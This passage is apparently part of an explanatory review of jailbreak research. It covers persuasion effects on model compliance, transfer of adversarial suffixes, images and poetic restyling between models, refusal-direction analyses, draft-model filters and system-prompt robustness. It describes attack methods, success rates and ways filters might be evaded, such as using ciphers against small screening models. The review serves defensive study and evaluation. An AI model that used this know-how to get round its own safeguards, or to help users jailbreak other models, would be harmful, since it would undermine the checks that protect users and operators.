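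Other features of a prompt can also have a large effect on compliance. None of the controls used the principle under test, and all asked for the same six substances, yet their average compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point range is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. The control for social proof got more compliance than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity, so a researcher who compared any of those prompts with it could have concluded that persuasion reduces compliance. The range isn't a pure measure of prompt sensitivity, because the controls were not paraphrases of one another. They set up different situations and sometimes used different formats.

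Commitment had the largest effect of the principles, but its persuasive version also included an earlier exchange that the control lacked. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra text, which could act as evidence about how the conversation should continue, as in the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues.

The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point increase may not apply to requests that models almost always refuse, such as help with weapons. The researchers also scored how detailed each response was, using a language model whose ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.73. They did not test whether the instructions would work, and research on the jailbreak tax found that a detailed answer can still be wrong.

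Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these patterns from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and help their relatives, and from training that rewards agreeable responses. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it against others, such as that persuasive prompts look less like the requests covered in safety training. In some conversations, the models' written reasoning described the tactic, in one case as the user trying to "butter me up", but compliance still rose in the experiment as a whole.

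### Whether larger and newer models are steadier

Larger models usually score higher, but the evidence on whether they are less sensitive to wording is mixed. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads at every size of Llama 2. Cao and colleagues found a standard deviation across wordings of 13 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 16 for the 70-billion-parameter one. But *ProSA* (2024), by Zhuo and colleagues, found larger models comparatively robust, according to Alkaeed's review of earlier work.

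Su and colleagues conclude that model size doesn't help, though their figures are mixed. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the spread for Llama 3.1 from 18 to 16 points on MMLU and from 6 to 3 on ARC-Challenge, but raised it from 29 to 40 on common-sense questions.

In the results from Hua and colleagues, the standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 2 points or less for every model when a language model judged the answers. This included small open models from 2024, so the steadier results owe more to better scoring than to newer models. GPT-4.1 mini also got 96% of these questions right, which leaves little room for wording to make a difference. A fairer test of a strong model would use questions that it gets right about half the time.

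The persuasion effect fell from 39 points in the preliminary study to 16 in the later one, and Meincke and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models are more resistant. But the later study also used different prompts and dropped the request for an insult, which was easier to obtain. Separating these causes would require running the same prompts and requests on both generations of models. All three newer models are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, so the result may not hold for the largest models on sale in late 2026.

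## Experiments on transfer: one model's jailbreak tried on another

In a transfer experiment, researchers find prompts that succeed on a source model and send them unchanged to one or more target models. They usually report the results in a table with a row for each source, a column for each target and a success rate in each cell. The rates matter because an attacker can find jailbreaks on a downloaded open model and then try them on a company's model. Some methods of finding jailbreaks need access to a model's weights or many thousands of attempts, which a company can prevent on its own service but not on a model the attacker has downloaded.

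### How a transfer rate can mislead

Suppose the tester from the bakery example has 100 jailbreak prompts, each asking for a different recipe. Fifty of them work on the first bakery's chatbot, and the tester then tries the prompts on a rival's chatbot. The tester could calculate several rates from the results.

| What the tester counts on the rival's chatbot | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 prompts that worked before, lenient judge | 30 | 60% |
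| The same 50 prompts, strict judge | 10 | 20% |
| All 100 prompts, lenient judge | 33 | 33% |
| Plain requests for the same 50 recipes, lenient judge | 25 | 50% |

The rival's chatbot gives half of these recipes to anyone who asks directly, so the jailbreaks raised the rate by only 10 points. A third bakery's chatbot might give out 48 of the 50 recipes however the customer asks, and its column would show 96% transfer. With real models, the judge can matter even more. The translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested could show near-total transfer or almost none, depending on the judge.

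Luck on the source model can make transfer look worse than it is. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of success per attempt on each of two chatbots. A tester sends each prompt to the first chatbot once and keeps the ones that work. Only about 20% of those will work on the second chatbot, which looks like a steep drop from 100%. But only about 20% would work on the first chatbot if the tester sent them again.

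Transfer also depends on direction. If 50 of the 100 prompts work on chatbot A, 10 work on B and 8 work on both, transfer from A to B is 8 out of 50, or 16%, while transfer from B to A is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Published results show similar asymmetries. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports much weaker transfer into a model with 120 billion parameters than into other open models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which studies a public competition, reports that attacks made on more resistant models transferred better. As the bakery example shows, some asymmetry is expected even if the two models have no special similarity, because a prompt that works on a well-protected model has already overcome stronger defenses.

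### Optimised strings and the word "universal"

The dispute about transfer began with strings of characters that a search program finds and an attacker adds to the end of a request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that strings found on small open models succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the small open models, was trained on ChatGPT's responses.

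Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested jailbreak strings, which they call triggers, on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. The models that resisted had been trained with preference optimisation, which favours responses that people or other models prefer to the alternatives, and were very hard to jailbreak even with strings made specifically for them. Models that had only learned to imitate sample responses refused plain harmful requests but were highly vulnerable to the strings.

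A transfer rate can be low because the string exploits a peculiarity of its source model, or because the target resists such strings wherever they come from. To tell which, researchers also have to attack the target directly. The difference in resistance is more certain than its link to preference optimisation, because models trained with and without preference optimisation often come from different developers and learn from different safety data.

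A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Some researchers still regard the transfer of strings as well established, including Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. One of its co-authors, Zico Kolter, also worked on the 2023 study. Both positions can be right if strings often transfer to some models but not to all. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the source model and how similarly the two models represent text internally.

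### Images that worked on only one model

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models that accept pictures as well as text. Researchers had reasons to expect transfer, because optimised images could already make individual models misbehave, and altered images that fool one image classifier often fool others. In the experiments, a program adjusted an image until the source model gave harmful answers to many different requests. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and useful the responses were.

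The image always succeeded on the model it was made for, but it had little or no effect on any other. Other models were no more vulnerable if they shared a language model or an image-processing component with the original model, or if they lacked safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues then made single images to attack eight models at once. These images jailbroke all eight, including on requests not used to make them, but failed on every model outside the group.

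Partial transfer appeared only between nearly identical models. In one test, the models started from the same parameters, but some were trained on extra data. An image that scored about 87.5% on its source model raised the score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. In another test, the target was a later version of the source, trained for three passes through the same data instead of one. The image scored about 40% on it, not far above the roughly 30% it scored without an attack. Transfer failed completely when the target started from the same parameters but went through an additional stage of training.

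An attack on eight near-copies of a target transferred strongly to most of the targets tested. This helps an attacker only if near-copies are available, which is more likely for an open model with many published variants than for a commercial one.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks may transfer poorly because the search program has so many images to choose from. There are about 10 to the power of 2,000,000 possible images of the size they used, but only about 10 to the power of 100 strings of 20 tokens. The program may therefore find an image that exploits peculiarities of a particular model. It also took about as many steps to jailbreak eight models as one, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious efforts, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

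Newer image attacks have not done much better on commercial models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), the success rate on GPT-5 was 26% with the new attack and 24% without it, while on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 20% with the attack and 30% without. Without those baselines, the 26% and 20% could be mistaken for moderate transfer. For models that accept sound, *GRM* (2026) found that altered recordings usually lost some of their effect on other models, though those made on one source model were a partial exception.

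### Prompts in ordinary language

A jailbreak prompt in ordinary language relies on the meaning or framing of a request, and different models may respond to these in similar ways. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), compared such prompts, written by another language model, with optimised strings. Robey generated both kinds of prompt against the open model Vicuna 13B, then tried only the successful ones on other models.

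| Target model | Ordinary-language prompts | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 25% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary-language attack succeeded on more requests than the strings did on GPT-3.5, about 46 against 32, although the strings had the higher transfer percentage. Each percentage is a share of the requests on which that attack had already succeeded with Vicuna, which were 88 out of 100 for ordinary language and 56 out of 100 for the strings. On GPT-4, the gap widens to about 24 requests against 2.

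Robey found no jailbreak even when aiming the ordinary-language attack directly at Claude 2.1, so the zero in the table reflects general resistance. With Gemini, a direct attack succeeded on 73 of the 100 requests, while prompts transferred from Vicuna succeeded on about 22, so the transfer test missed much of Gemini's vulnerability.

Robey chose a judge that rarely labeled failures as successes. Against expert labels on 100 responses, it labeled 7% of failures as successes and missed 47% of real successes. The rates of 1% to 4% in the table could therefore be judging errors, and some of the higher rates may be too low. The differences on GPT-4 and Gemini are large enough to support Robey's conclusion that ordinary-language prompts transfer more readily, at least for these two attacks and one source model. Robey attributes the difference to weaknesses that models share because they learn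 from similar data, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

A larger study used no source model. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests in verse, then sent both versions to 25 models from nine providers and collected one response per prompt. Because nobody had selected the rewritten requests for success on a particular model, chance successes on a source model could not distort the comparison. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote. The average success rates by provider were as follows:

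| Provider | Plain requests | Restyled requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The rise ranged from 3 points for Anthropic to 62 for DeepSeek. A low rate on plain requests did not guarantee a low rate on restyled ones. Moonshot AI and Qwen had lower rates than Meta on the plain requests but higher rates on the restyled ones. The word "universal" in the title is too strong for these results, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful responses to the restyled requests (0.6%) than to the plain ones (2.3%).

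Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 prompts by hand, which succeeded 62% of the time on average. The abstract's headline comparison uses this figure, but the larger set is better evidence about differences between models, because with 20 prompts and one response to each, a single response changes a model's rate by five points. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hand-written prompts succeeded 45% of the time and the larger set 9.7%.

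DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the requests, served as a judge and was one of the targets. The success rate against it rose by 54 points, less than for the other two DeepSeek models, so there is no obvious sign that it was more vulnerable to its own rewrites. The judges could count willing engagement with a harmful request as a success, so the rates don't show how many answers would have been useful. In the GPT-5 family, the smallest model had the lowest rate. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand restyled requests, in which case some of their apparent resistance is a lack of ability.

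The same research group later tried five other kinds of restyling on 31 models. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 3.84% for plain requests and about 55% for restyled ones. Anthropic again had the lowest rate, but this time it was 16.7%, and OpenAI's was around 42%. The two studies used different models and judges, so the rise from OpenAI's earlier 8.7% doesn't measure the effect of style alone. It still suggests that a provider should not treat good results on one style as evidence of resistance to others. Even within the second study, rates for the five kinds ranged from 37% to 65%.

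### Transfer tables from 2026

Transfer rates published in 2026 vary widely. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) reports rates of 76% to 96% for an ordinary-language attack tried between five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had average success rates of 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro.

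These figures don't show that the first attack is better, because the studies used different targets. None of the five models in *Obscure but Effective* came from Anthropic, whose models had the lowest rates among the commercial targets in *JailBound*. Newer models were not always more resistant. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.2%), and GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher one than GPT-4.1 (29.5%). *JailBound* tested an earlier generation of models, as all three companies had released newer ones by the time it appeared in November 2026.

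The number of attempts matters for transfer too. *ECHO* (2026) reports a 65% success rate for prompts made on Gemma 3 12B and tried on Qwen2.5 7B, but it used 25 prompts for each request. If one success among the 25 is enough, and the prompts succeed independently with the same probability, each prompt needs only about a 4% chance of success to produce that rate.

### Filters and patches

Transfer experiments usually test models through the developer's API, while consumer products may have additional filters. Bisconti and colleagues used the providers' default settings and did not test filters that a business might add. Such filters could reverse which model appears more vulnerable. For example, a jailbreak might succeed on 50% of requests to one model and 20% of requests to another. If the first product's filter blocks 90% of those successes and the second's blocks half, the final rates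 are 5% and 10%.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, found that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one safety filter. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. This is plausible for products with good filters, but each product has only the filters its developer chose, and these may miss a technique that another filter would catch. Filters also sometimes block harmless requests, and Xin and colleagues found that the balance between catching jailbreaks and allowing harmless requests could be improved.

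A filter can also stop some kinds of jailbreak better than others. Robey tested a filter that blocks unexpected text, as measured by perplexity. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of optimised strings from 56% to 3%, but that of ordinary-language prompts only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, it cut the rate for ordinary-language prompts more, from 51% to 17%. A transfer table for unfiltered models may therefore understate the advantage of ordinary-language prompts on some filtered products.

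A table of results also describes the models only as they were on the day of the test. Zou and colleagues note on their project page that companies can often patch hand-made jailbreaks easily. They also shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, which gave the companies time to respond. Robey's 4% for strings on GPT-4 is far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported as their best result on the GPT models, but the strings, model versions and judges all differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any patches.

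To measure how long jailbreaks keep working, researchers would have to send the same prompts to the same product repeatedly over several months, along with plain requests to detect general changes in how often it refuses. The test on later versions of a vision-language model comes closest. In that test, ordinary further training removed most of the jailbreak's effect without any deliberate patch. But the test covered only one image attack on an open model, and an ordinary-language prompt that exploits a weakness shared by many models might survive an update much better.

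## Studies of model internals: why some jailbreaks transfer

Robey attributed transfer to weaknesses that models share because they learn from similar data, but success rates can't show what those weaknesses are. Researchers can also read an open model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. If two models represent prompts in similar ways, the same jailbreak might have the same effect inside both.

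### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the published version of their 2025 paper. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from each model. A language model scored the roughly two million responses from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT method.

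A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten responses, and its success is its highest score. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 1, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1. To measure transfer, the researchers selected the prompts whose strength on the source model was above some threshold, then averaged their success on the target. The target therefore had ten chances to fail on each prompt, so a high transfer rate doesn't mean the prompts work reliably on it. Nearly one prompt in five got both the lowest and the highest possible score within its ten responses.

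The researchers compared two models using only harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the other prompts whose activations were closest to its own in each model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Here is an invented example with five prompts, where each list contains the two closest.

| Request | Closest in model A | Closest in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Soup, toast | Soup, toast | 2 |
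| Make soup | Bread, toast | Bread, toast | 2 |
| Give a wedding toast | Soup, bread | Birthday card, thank-you letter | 0 |
| Write a birthday card | Thank-you letter, toast | Toast, thank-you letter | 2 |
| Write a thank-you letter | Birthday card, toast | Birthday card, toast | 2 |

The lists share eight of their ten prompts, so the similarity is 0.8. Model A groups the wedding toast with the food prompts. The real comparison used about 10,000 prompts and lists of 100, and few pairs of models scored above 0.5. The measure compares lists of prompts rather than activations, so it works even for models that have different numbers of activations or split text into tokens differently.

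The 20 models form 380 pairs of source and target. Prompts transferred more often when they were strong on the source model and when the two models were similar. In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) called the correlation with similarity loose, though no very similar pair had low transfer. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Prompts that wrap a request in a persona or a hypothetical situation transferred far more often than prompts that encode it in a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks in ordinary language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of each model. Differences in the models' abilities could produce the same pattern. In an example from the talk, a jailbreak failed because the model misread the garbled request and gave harmless advice about something else. Persona prompts don't transfer to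 every model. According to Angell, one well-known role-play prompt worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models and poorly on the rest.

### The refusal direction

Similarity between models gives no indication of what a jailbreak changes inside them. For that, researchers often look at the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a model, recorded the activations at the last token, and subtracted one average from the other:

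refusal direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

Subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, as Ball, Kolter and colleagues summarise in their study of optimised strings. The direction therefore affects the model's behaviour as well as reflecting it.

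In a hypothetical model with only two activations, harmful requests average (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference between them, (4, 0), so only the first number matters for refusal. If adding a string to a harmful request changes its activations from (6, 2) to (2, 5), the string has moved them 4 units away from refusal and 3 units sideways.

Ball and colleagues measured these shifts on a large scale. For each of four small models, they generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every string on the other 99 requests. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests on a single model. They then used a statistical model to estimate how three factors, considered together, changed the odds of success. For each factor, the table shows what the odds are multiplied by when that factor rises by one standard deviation.

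| Factor | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly the plain request points towards refusal | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | No clear effect |
| How far the string pushes away from refusal | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| How far the string shifts the request sideways | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

If a string has a 1% chance of success on some request to Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger would multiply its odds by about 21, raising the chance to about 18%. The push had a large effect on three of the models and a smaller one on Llama 3.2. The sideways shift raised the chance of success on two models and lowered it on the other two. The effect of the plain request's own position was less consistent than the table suggests. When the researchers considered it without the other factors, it had a clear effect only on Vicuna.

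On every model, similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so it was little help in predicting whether a string that worked on one request would work on another. A few strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

The result for the push explains less than it seems to. The researchers measured the push at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, when the activations may already reflect whether it will refuse. The push could therefore predict whether the model refuses without explaining why. It shows where the strings act, but not why a particular string produces a large push or why it would do so in a second model.

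There is little evidence on that second question, because Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. Strings made on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama 3.2. The same factors predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen as within Qwen. In the other direction, no factor had a statistically significant effect, probably because so few strings worked. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, 2025) attributes the limited transfer of such strings to overfitting: they depend on the exact parameters of the source model.

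Other kinds of jailbreak may also work by making a request look less harmful to the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a direction extracted from one class of jailbreaks can help block classes with quite different wording, and that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken the model's internal signal of harmfulness. Angell thinks this explanation fits optimised strings better than persona prompts, which seem to create a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. On this view, jailbreaks exploit several weaknesses, which may be why nobody has yet found a single cause.

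### Changing the input or changing the activations

Text jailbreaks often transfer between models, but the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested hardly did. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that attacks on the input can transfer because all models receive it in the same form, while attacks on a model's internal activations usually can't because each model arranges its activations in its own way.

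They first prove this for a simple case, in which two networks give the same output for every input but store their activations differently. Suppose each network has the same two activations, in opposite orders. The first network outputs twice its first activation, and the second outputs twice its second. For some input, the first holds (3, 1) and the second holds (1, 3), so both output 6. An attacker who alters the input so that the first network holds (4, 1) also makes the second hold (1, 4), and both output 8. If the attacker instead adds 1 directly to each network's first activation, the first network's output rises to 8 but the second's stays at 6.

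Real models have thousands of activations, which makes accidental transfer very unlikely. If the second network's activations are a random rotation of the first's, and H is the number of activations, the best internal attack on the first network has an average effect on the second, ignoring its sign, of about

√(2 / (πH))

times its original effect. For 4,096 activations, the number in some small Llama models, this is 1.2%. Half the time, the effect is also in the wrong direction for the attacker. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments.

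The researchers trained ten image classifiers with the same design and pictures, differing only in their random starting points. Pictures altered to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Changes to one classifier's activations rarely worked on another, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. The researchers then attacked language models by adjusting internal numbers that need not correspond to any words. These attacks almost never worked on independently developed models, but they transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in some additional training. Even on the source model, the success of these attacks varied a lot from one random start to the next.

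In a vision-language model, a picture seems to act more like an internal change than like text. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, an image component analyses the picture and a projector converts the result into activations for the language model. Each model has its own projector, and after this conversion no two models represented the same pictures in similar ways, even if they used the same language model. Attacks did transfer when the researchers bypassed the projector and applied them just after it. Text jailbreaks also transferred between these models, though success on different targets ranged from 0% to 100%. Sharing a language model seemed to matter more for this transfer than sharing an image component.

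This account fits the earlier finding that image jailbreaks transferred only between near-copies, whose projectors would also be nearly the same. Its weak point is that it classifies pictures as internal, although a picture is also an input and every model in the experiment can receive the same one. The models differ in how they convert the picture, so the explanation depends more on the projectors than on a general distinction between inputs and internals. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 version of the paper, accordingly puts more emphasis on whether the models' internal spaces align, and suggests that mismatched components could serve as a natural defence. Neither version tests models that process pictures and text together from the start. Image jailbreaks have also failed to transfer between some of those models, and Gupta and colleagues can only guess that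 the reason is the same.

Internal alignment is also stricter than the similarity that Angell and colleagues measured. Reordering a network's activations doesn't change which prompts are closest to each other, so the two networks in the example above would have a perfect similarity of 1.0, even though the internal attack on one fails on the other. Two models can therefore organise text similarly, which may be enough for a text jailbreak to transfer, even if an internal attack does not. Gupta and colleagues' measurements fit this distinction. On a score of overall arrangement, some independently developed pairs reached 0.99, about as high as versions of a single model. On a score that compares activations number by number, the independent pairs were below 0.05, while versions of a single model were above 0.9.

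### Cause, scale and training data

Similarity and transfer could be correlated because both depend on something else, such as how carefully a developer trained its models to refuse. Angell and colleagues therefore made one model more like the other in each of three pairs, and transfer from the altered model to the other increased. Resistance could also carry over. According to Angell, one altered model began to refuse a role-play prompt that it had previously answered and that the model it now resembled also refused.

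This is better evidence than the correlation, but making one model more like another changes many things at once. Angell accepts that similarity may be a proxy for some other factor. Someone at the talk pointed out that a Llama model before and after refusal training would have almost the same representations of ordinary text but behave very differently on harmful requests. Angell agreed that such counterexamples are possible, but replied that harmless prompts are a demanding test, so a correlation found with them is more impressive than one found with harmful prompts. That is a fair defence of the average result, but the average is less useful to an attacker or developer who wants to know about a particular pair of models.

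Adding or removing the refusal direction changes a model's refusals, so its effect within a model is causal. But the only evidence that it governs transfer between models is one regression on one pair of models. The experiments on internal attacks come closest to isolating a cause, because the ten classifiers differed only in their starting points and the 13 Llama versions only in later training. However, these experiments explain the failure of attacks that most people outside a laboratory can't carry out, and are less useful for explaining why one text jailbreak transfers and another doesn't.

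All of these studies used open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, because outsiders can't read the activations of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Gupta and colleagues note the hypothesis that models' internal representations converge as the models grow, in which case even internal attacks could one day transfer. Angell and colleagues found a tighter correlation among larger models, which is consistent with this, but they compared models of 14 billion parameters and up with smaller ones, all from three families. The poetry results from Bisconti and colleagues are a reason for caution, because success rates on restyled requests varied widely between providers even though commercial models presumably learn from much of the same public text. Safety training and other safeguards can evidently make a large difference, whatever the models' representations have in common.

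The studies also disagree about why models share this weakness. Angell and colleagues present transfer as a result of how models represent language rather than a fragile by-product of safety training. Shared origins offer a simpler explanation, since models in one family often share training data, and developers train some models on the responses of others. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that researchers could use a Llama 2 model's activations to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer to models fine-tuned from it, with an accuracy of around 75% or more.

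These explanations are compatible. Similar data could lead two models to represent requests in similar ways, and the same wording could then move both away from refusal. The ten image classifiers show that a shared design and shared data are enough for input attacks to transfer, even when the internal arrangements differ, but they don't show that both are necessary. To separate the effects, researchers would need models with the same design and safety training but different data. None of these studies had such models, which would be expensive to train at a realistic size.

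### Screening prompts with small models

Developers can also use transfer to detect jailbreaks. A filter that reads only the prompt misses some of them, while one that also reads the answer has to wait for the large model to write it. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tried a compromise in which a tiny model drafts answers first. The filter reads these drafts along with the prompt, and the prompt reaches the large model only if few of the drafts look harmful. The drafts can be badly written because the user never sees them.

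In the main test, the small model wrote 20 drafts, and the system blocked the prompt if the filter flagged more than 15% of them, or at least four. The two small models used for drafting had 125 and 135 million parameters, while two of the three models they protected had about 70 billion. This defense can help even if a jailbreak works only some of the time on the small model, as long as it produces harmful drafts more often than ordinary prompts, which produced almost none.

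With the better draft model, the filter missed an average of 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than when it read only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for optimised strings but less than 8% for readable prompts that a program had evolved. The filter also missed an average of 17.4% fewer jailbreaks than the filter that read the large model's full answer, but results varied so widely that the drafts probably did worse in some combinations. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama 3 70B, detection took under a second with drafts, compared with 101.6 seconds when the filter waited for the full answer.

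The system passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as the prompt-only filter, but these were general writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer asking about malware, would be a harder test, because they might still lead a tiny model to write something the filter flags.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from transfer. Cai and colleagues compared the drafts for jailbreak prompts with drafts for harmless prompts, but not with drafts for plain harmful requests. A tiny model with weak safety training might answer a plain harmful request too. The drafts would then help by spelling out what the user wants, even if the jailbreak had no effect on the small model. Comparing against drafts for plain requests would settle this.

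An attacker who knows about the screening could look for a prompt that gets harmless drafts from the small model and a harmful answer from the large one. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the models split text into tokens differently. But the large model can understand things that the small one can't, and the time-lock proof by Ball, Gluch and colleagues shows how a gap in ability can defeat a fast filter. An attacker might exploit the same gap with a cipher, since a tiny model that can't decode the request will write nonsense that looks harmless to the filter. The protected models date from 2024 or earlier, and the gap between a draft model this small and a leading model of late 2026 would be much wider.

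## Tests of instructions as a means of control

Filters and small screening models act from outside the model that answers. Most operators start with the easier step of writing what they want in a system prompt. How well this works depends on whether the instruction conflicts with nothing, contradicts the user's request, or hinders another goal the same operator has set.

### Instructions that nobody contradicts

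Models sometimes fail to follow an instruction even when nothing conflicts with it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave models ordinary tasks, with up to three extra requirements in the system prompt that a program could check. GPT-4o scored 78.1% and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 93.8%.

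Models fail more often when they are given more instructions. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring certain words under certain conditions. They then sent messages that triggered the conditions without arguing with the rules or trying to trick the model. All five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew.

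Some of that fall is simple arithmetic if a pass requires the model to keep every rule. If a model keeps each rule independently with probability q, it keeps all m of them with probability

qᵐ

A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all five of five rules 77% of the time and all 20 of 20 rules 36% of the time. For the 20-rule figure to fall to 5%, the model would have to follow each rule only about 86% of the time. Either the models were that unreliable on single rules, or the rules interfered with one another. Mu and colleagues lean towards interference and compare it to an overloaded working memory. The real system prompts they collected from two public libraries of custom chatbots contained an average of 5.1 checkable rules.

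A long conversation can also make a model stop following its instructions. In 504 test cases, the researchers filled the conversation with 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role-play, and checked whether the model still did the task its system prompt assigned. GPT-4o did so 54.6% of the time. When they examined one model more closely, examples spread over several turns distracted it more than the same number in a single message, and adding more examples increased the distraction. This fits the theory of Wolf and colleagues, in which each piece of text counts as evidence about how the conversation should continue.

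*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched Claude models for unwanted habits learned from their training data, with and without the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them. The prompts made these habits much rarer and harder to reproduce, but did not eliminate them. The prompts' detailed descriptions of good behaviour may have counteracted the habits, or any long text at the start of the conversation may have had a similar effect. Testing a system prompt of equal length on an irrelevant topic would help to distinguish between these explanations.

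### How a model learns to rank instructions

When a user contradicts the system prompt, the model needs a way to decide which to follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. The researchers, at OpenAI, tried to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the system prompt the highest priority and text from tools such as web search the lowest.

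The researchers did not want the model to ignore all user instructions, so some of the training data contained compatible instructions. A language model wrote requests with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split them into pieces. The researchers put the pieces at different levels, for example "write a poem" in the system prompt and "use Spanish" in the user's message. They then trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system prompt.

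The researchers trained the model to respond to conflicting instructions as if it had never received the lower-ranking one. For example, if the system prompt asks for the main verbs in a passage, and the passage contains an order to do something else, the correct response lists the verbs, including the ones in the order. To collect such responses, the researchers added a warning not to obey anything in the passage and discarded the cases in which the model obeyed anyway. They then trained the model on the rest with the warning removed, so that it would behave as if the warning were still there. If no sensible answer was possible, the model learned to refuse.

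Wallace and colleagues compared the new model with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had similar training without these examples. The new model resisted attacks better in all of the main tests. The largest improvement, 63%, was in protecting the system prompt from users who tried to extract it. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the added training data contained no jailbreaks.

They also tried describing the ranking in the system prompt without the training. Training worked far better, though adding the description improved the trained model further in some tests. This is one of the few direct comparisons between putting a rule in the prompt and training a model to follow it.

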